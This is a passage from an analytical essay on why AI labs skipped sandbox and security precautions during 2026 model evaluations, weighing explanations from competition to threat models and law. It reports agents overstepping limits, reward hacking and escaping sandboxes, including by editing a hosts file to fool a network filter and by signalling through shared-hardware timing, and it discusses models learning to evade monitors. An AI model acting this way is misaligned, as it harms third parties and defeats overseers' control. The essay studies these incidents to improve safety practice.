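A company in a race should skip precautions that slow its research, while a public body with nothing to sell should keep them.

In its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity". Its technical report describes the earlier network controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how the company understood the threat at the time. These statements confirm that strict controls have drawbacks, but not that OpenAI had gone without them for that reason.

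The evidence of haste is more direct at Anthropic, which by the spring of 2026 was producing training tasks for its models faster than its systems could check them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. Outside testers are rushed too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

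AISI is the obvious counterexample. It often tests models before they go on sale, so it might have felt the same pressure to hurry as the companies. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5 before the July exercise, so that model's launch did not depend on the result.

The companies have also accepted delays that would be unexpected if they were simply racing each other. Months before any of the accidents became public, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek, and delayed its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

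Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) summed up the two companies' slowdowns with "But neither is stopping." That fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which competition limits how long a company will pause but doesn't prevent it from pausing. This version would also explain why Anthropic wants the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way to slow down together, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too.

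Competition is weakest as an explanation for why people skipped precautions that take almost no effort. A tester can list the permitted targets in a few sentences, but Anthropic's prompts at Irregular had no such list. Overworked people do forget easy precautions, so competition may have done harm by leaving staff too busy to think of them, without anyone deciding that safety wasn't worth the effort. This is an inference, because no lab has published an account of how its staff made these choices.

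### What practitioners know about security

Another explanation is that machine learning researchers never learned how to protect a system from an attacker. Several studies have examined what practitioners know, mostly about adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool, corrupt or steal a model.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a separate project from the legal study of the same year, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer of machine learning systems and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organizations. In some small organizations, one person held both roles. Of the 25 organizations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

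The security staff were not much better prepared. One analyst worried about fraudulent emails and malware but considered attacks on models "futuristic". Because large companies published the popular machine learning libraries, many analysts assumed that someone had already tested them against such attacks. The sample leaned toward organizations that should have been careful, including ten in cybersecurity and others in healthcare, banking and government.

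*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) drew on 15 interviews with practitioners. In all 13 that touched on defenses, the practitioner mentioned an ordinary one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing. The practitioners accepted ordinary security threats as real but had more doubts about attacks on models, and one couldn't see what an attacker would gain. They had heard of sandboxing, but that doesn't mean they could build a secure sandbox.

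A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), questioned 139 practitioners and found that how much defense an organization put in place depended on whether it had faced threats or expected to be a target. Practitioners' prior knowledge of machine learning security also affected how they perceived the threats.

For a 2023 study, Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found that many had little exposure to adversarial machine learning or its tools. The study's title quotes one of them: "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". The researchers also blamed employers whose structure and goals favored other work, so their findings partly support the competition explanation too.

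In the newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals to test directly whether a person's background makes a difference. They recruited some of the participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity, and measured background by education and by work experience. Both measures of a security background correlated with concern about attacks on models, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) The two measures of a machine learning background had p-values of 0.056 and 0.101, both above that threshold.

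The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little in a group of 12. Ten of the 12 had also worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The result agrees with the earlier studies but adds little to them.

The studies also share a larger limitation: they concern attacks on models, whereas in July the models carried out the attacks. Even the project by Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft staff who wanted to improve machine learning security, deliberately left out reward hacking, the behavior behind the worst of the summer's accidents.

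Alderson gives better evidence about sandboxes, from another set of OpenAI agents that got online. Their sandbox blocked one common type of web request for sending data but left other ways open. It also let agents connect to any server whose name ended like those of Microsoft's cloud storage, without checking that the server belonged to Microsoft. A file on each agent's machine matched names to addresses, so the agents edited it to give an approved name to whatever server they wanted to reach. A security reviewer would probably have caught this quickly, because the filter relied on information that the agents controlled.

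Poor training can therefore explain some bad designs, but security expertise doesn't always prevent them. Irregular specializes in AI security, and its environments still leaked. Poor training also does little to explain why OpenAI let the run continue after the alarm of June 27. Alderson fairly asks whether anyone at the labs listens when security people say to stop the run, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone who said to stop. According to OpenAI, the on-call response staff advised that stopping was unnecessary. If those staff were security specialists, hiring more of them would not have been enough.

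### The model as the attacker

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they might get it. One possible explanation is that the labs' threat models covered thieves and customers who misuse a model, but not the model being tested. If so, we would expect the labs to have protected their secrets well and taken less care over tests that contained nothing worth stealing.

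Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as it stood in June 2026, defined security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models. It put harm that a model causes on its own under alignment, which mainly means training the model to behave. A sandbox that protects third parties from a model doesn't clearly belong under either heading, which may be why nobody took full responsibility for it.

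Anthropic's big security effort in the spring reached the clusters that held valuable models but missed the evaluations. Anthropic ran the affected tests on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. In July, it acknowledged that a cyber range full of fictional companies may look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

OpenAI had at least considered the model as a threat, and its network controls already addressed unauthorized outgoing connections and the difficulty of seeing what a model was doing online. But OpenAI seems to have expected a much less capable attacker. After the attack, it advised organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs continuous human direction or is limited by one person's attention.

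AISI also relied on experience with weaker models. It had not previously thought it clearly necessary to tell a model with alignment training to avoid real targets and not to deceive people.

Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* warned that a misaligned agent could itself become an attacker, months before anyone discovered that Irregular's environments were open. People who knew about this danger in general did not apply that knowledge to the tests they were running.

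A likely reason, based on Grosse and colleagues' survey, is that organizations adopt defenses when they have met a threat or expect to meet one. The security community learned in much the same way. Siva Kumar and colleagues recount that the Code Red worm led Microsoft to stop developing new software for two months in early 2002 so that its developers could fix known flaws alongside security experts. This work produced a standard routine for building secure software, which 122 organizations had adopted in some form by 2020. The number of reported flaws fell by 45 percent between Windows XP and its successor, Vista, though that figure comes from Microsoft employees and the routine may not explain the whole drop.

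### Downwind of the accident

Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compares the summer's incidents to accidents at a chemical plant. Governments regulate such plants because a leak can drift over people who have no contract with the owner. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) contrasts the incidents with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security update disabled roughly 8.5 million computers. The organizations directly affected by that failure had at least chosen to install the product, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

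Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A tester that doesn't pay for the damage will spend too little on preventing it, and will take better care of its own property than of other people's. This explains AISI's case much better than competition does, because AISI has no sales to protect and its accident mainly harmed GitHub and the people who had to deal with the agents there.

The order of events at OpenAI also fits this explanation. The company let the run continue in June, investigated more deeply when the agents knocked out its own server, and stopped the evaluations after an alert about its own systems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cared less about strangers, because the company could see alarms on its own network but not on Hugging Face's, and that alone would produce the same order.

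Victims can't put pressure on a tester if they don't know what happened. By the time Anthropic announced its first three incidents, it had been in touch with two of the three companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it might never have heard a complaint from either.

A proposed benchmark shows how a tester can save money by shifting risk to outsiders. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked for a harder test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. His team would need to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where Russia and North Korea also bid. A test with ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it. According to Canal, one leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could find new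 flaws on the open internet. The company may only have meant that the model could read public code. If it meant searching live systems, the plan would have saved money by putting the owners of those systems at risk.

The problem also extends beyond hacking tests. Mogull warned in August that any organization whose agents have passwords and network access is running its own small chemical plant. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the reported cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

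The comparison with chemical leaks has limits. Mogull thinks these may be the first significant computer accidents to hit an organization with no relationship to the company responsible, but OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. The Morris worm also did much the same to thousands of machines in 1988, though a student was responsible and not a company. Unlike a gas, a model can search for a way into other systems. Engineers can also estimate how far a known chemical will spread, whereas testers run the experiment partly to find out what the model can do. OpenAI gives a similar reason for doubting that its safety documents can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

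### Rules without much force

If weak law explains why some practices did not take hold, labs would adopt the practices a statute requires and be slower to adopt others. The history of penetration testing supports this. Testers get written permission because their work would otherwise be a crime, while no law penalized Anthropic for leaving the scope out of a prompt.

The labs did face some legal requirements before July. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched emerging rules in California and the European Union. The rules had evidently prompted the company to write the document, but agents were already using the package server to reach the internet that week, so the document had little effect on the part of the company where this was happening.

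The timing of the reforms suggests that law was not the main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic closed connections and added monitors within weeks of the first announcements, before any legislature could act. OpenAI later promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support". Public embarrassment and their own alarm seem to have prompted the companies to act faster than statutes had.

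Fear of future laws may have helped. Mogull predicts that governments will regulate the labs clumsily unless the labs can show that they are in control. Letters from politicians can also embarrass a company, although they don't let anyone inspect its sandboxes. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that an incident from April had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

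### Security rules that fit models badly

Machine learning researchers have good reasons not to copy every security rule. Retraining rarely removes a model's weakness completely, so a lab that refused partial remedies would have to give up most of the methods it knows for making models safer. Security engineers also use partial remedies, such as spam filters, but try not to rely on any single one.

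Monitoring is also harder during training than in an ordinary network. If a model loses reward in reinforcement learning whenever it sets off an alarm, it may learn to behave better or just to avoid the alarm. Anthropic therefore modified its monitor before using it in training, to avoid rewarding evasion. It also tries not to train on the model's written reasoning, because a model punished for suspicious thoughts may learn to hide its plans, which could make it impossible to monitor.

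Some researchers doubt that isolation can work for long. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that people will struggle to build a sandbox that holds something far more intelligent than they are. OpenAI's test of its new defenses gives this view some support. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents escaped from small virtual machines by combining several flaws, and sent signals between supposedly separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of several widely used programs, including the Linux kernel. The agents found no easy way out that the monitors would have missed, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

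None of this excuses leaving a connection open by mistake. Machine learning's own methods also failed to detect the danger, as Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. Until such checks improve, a lab has to assume that the model in the sandbox may behave badly, even if it did well in earlier tests.

### What the critics sell

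Many of the people who criticized the labs sell security products or advice. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes the chief executives of the security companies Acalvio and Above Security and an executive at Merlin Group. All three thought stronger test environments were needed or treated the failures as avoidable. The article describes a growing market of startups that secure AI sandboxes. NeuralTrust and the security company Sophos also published commentaries.

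Such companies benefit if customers believe that the accidents were preventable and that they can buy prevention. They have less reason to emphasize the alignment failure, which their products can't fix. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio told Axios that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the vulnerability is the environment, "not the model". That understates the models' role, since in several cases they continued after recognizing that a target was real.

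A criticism can be true even when the critic has a commercial interest in it, and readers can often check it. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* warns that permission to attack one target doesn't limit where a model goes, and advises people to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they prove otherwise. Anthropic now requires its testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, which is effectively the same precaution. The most useful precautions in the summer's cases were closing a connection, writing down the permitted targets and stopping a run after an alarm, none of which required a new product.

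The other side has interests too, and a reader who dismissed everyone with something to gain would have few sources left. In the Harvard Gazette interview, James Mickens describes cynics in the security community who suspect that labs publicize these escapes to make their models look powerful, perhaps before declaring that they have built artificial general intelligence. That theory doesn't easily explain why OpenAI published its decision to let the June run continue. Outside evaluators depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, and Chan said they "have to stay on their good side".

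### Which explanation fits which practice

The table matches each gap with the explanations that seem to fit it best. The matches are inferences from what the organizations did and published, and the last column gives the evidence that makes each one uncertain.

| Gap | Likeliest reasons | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Filters switched off in tests | Measurement | Very little, since even the critics mostly accept it |
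| Routes to the internet | Convenience and an outdated threat model | Anthropic had wanted no connection at Irregular |
| No live monitoring of some tests | An outdated threat model, with strangers bearing the harm | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June |
| No written scope | Trust in the model's training, and little legal pressure | Irregular knew the security field's customs |
| Runs that continued after an alarm | Pressure to finish, or too many false alarms | OpenAI hasn't explained its staff's advice |
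| Limits on outside audit | Weak law and a wish to control sensitive information | OpenAI gave METR more than any law required |

The practices that took hold fastest were those that a lab could adopt without anyone's permission and that benefited it directly, such as closing its network or attacking its own sandbox. After agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems on July 19, the company had its own reason to want a better sandbox, apart from any concern for outsiders. The accidents led labs to correct their threat models, and the new precautions protected the labs' own property as well as other people's.

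An outside audit is different because most of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. It doesn't lower a model's test score, and METR's six days at OpenAI can't have slowed research much. But an auditor may find something that helps a rival, a regulator or a plaintiff. Unless the law requires it, a lab has little reason to let outsiders decide what to examine.

The labs' concern about secrets may still be sincere. If it is their main concern, they should be willing to let auditors choose what to investigate, as long as the auditors work on the premises and publish nothing confidential. If they mainly want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, they will keep restricting what auditors can investigate. The first time one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators wants to publish a finding that the company dislikes, the company's response could provide some evidence either way.
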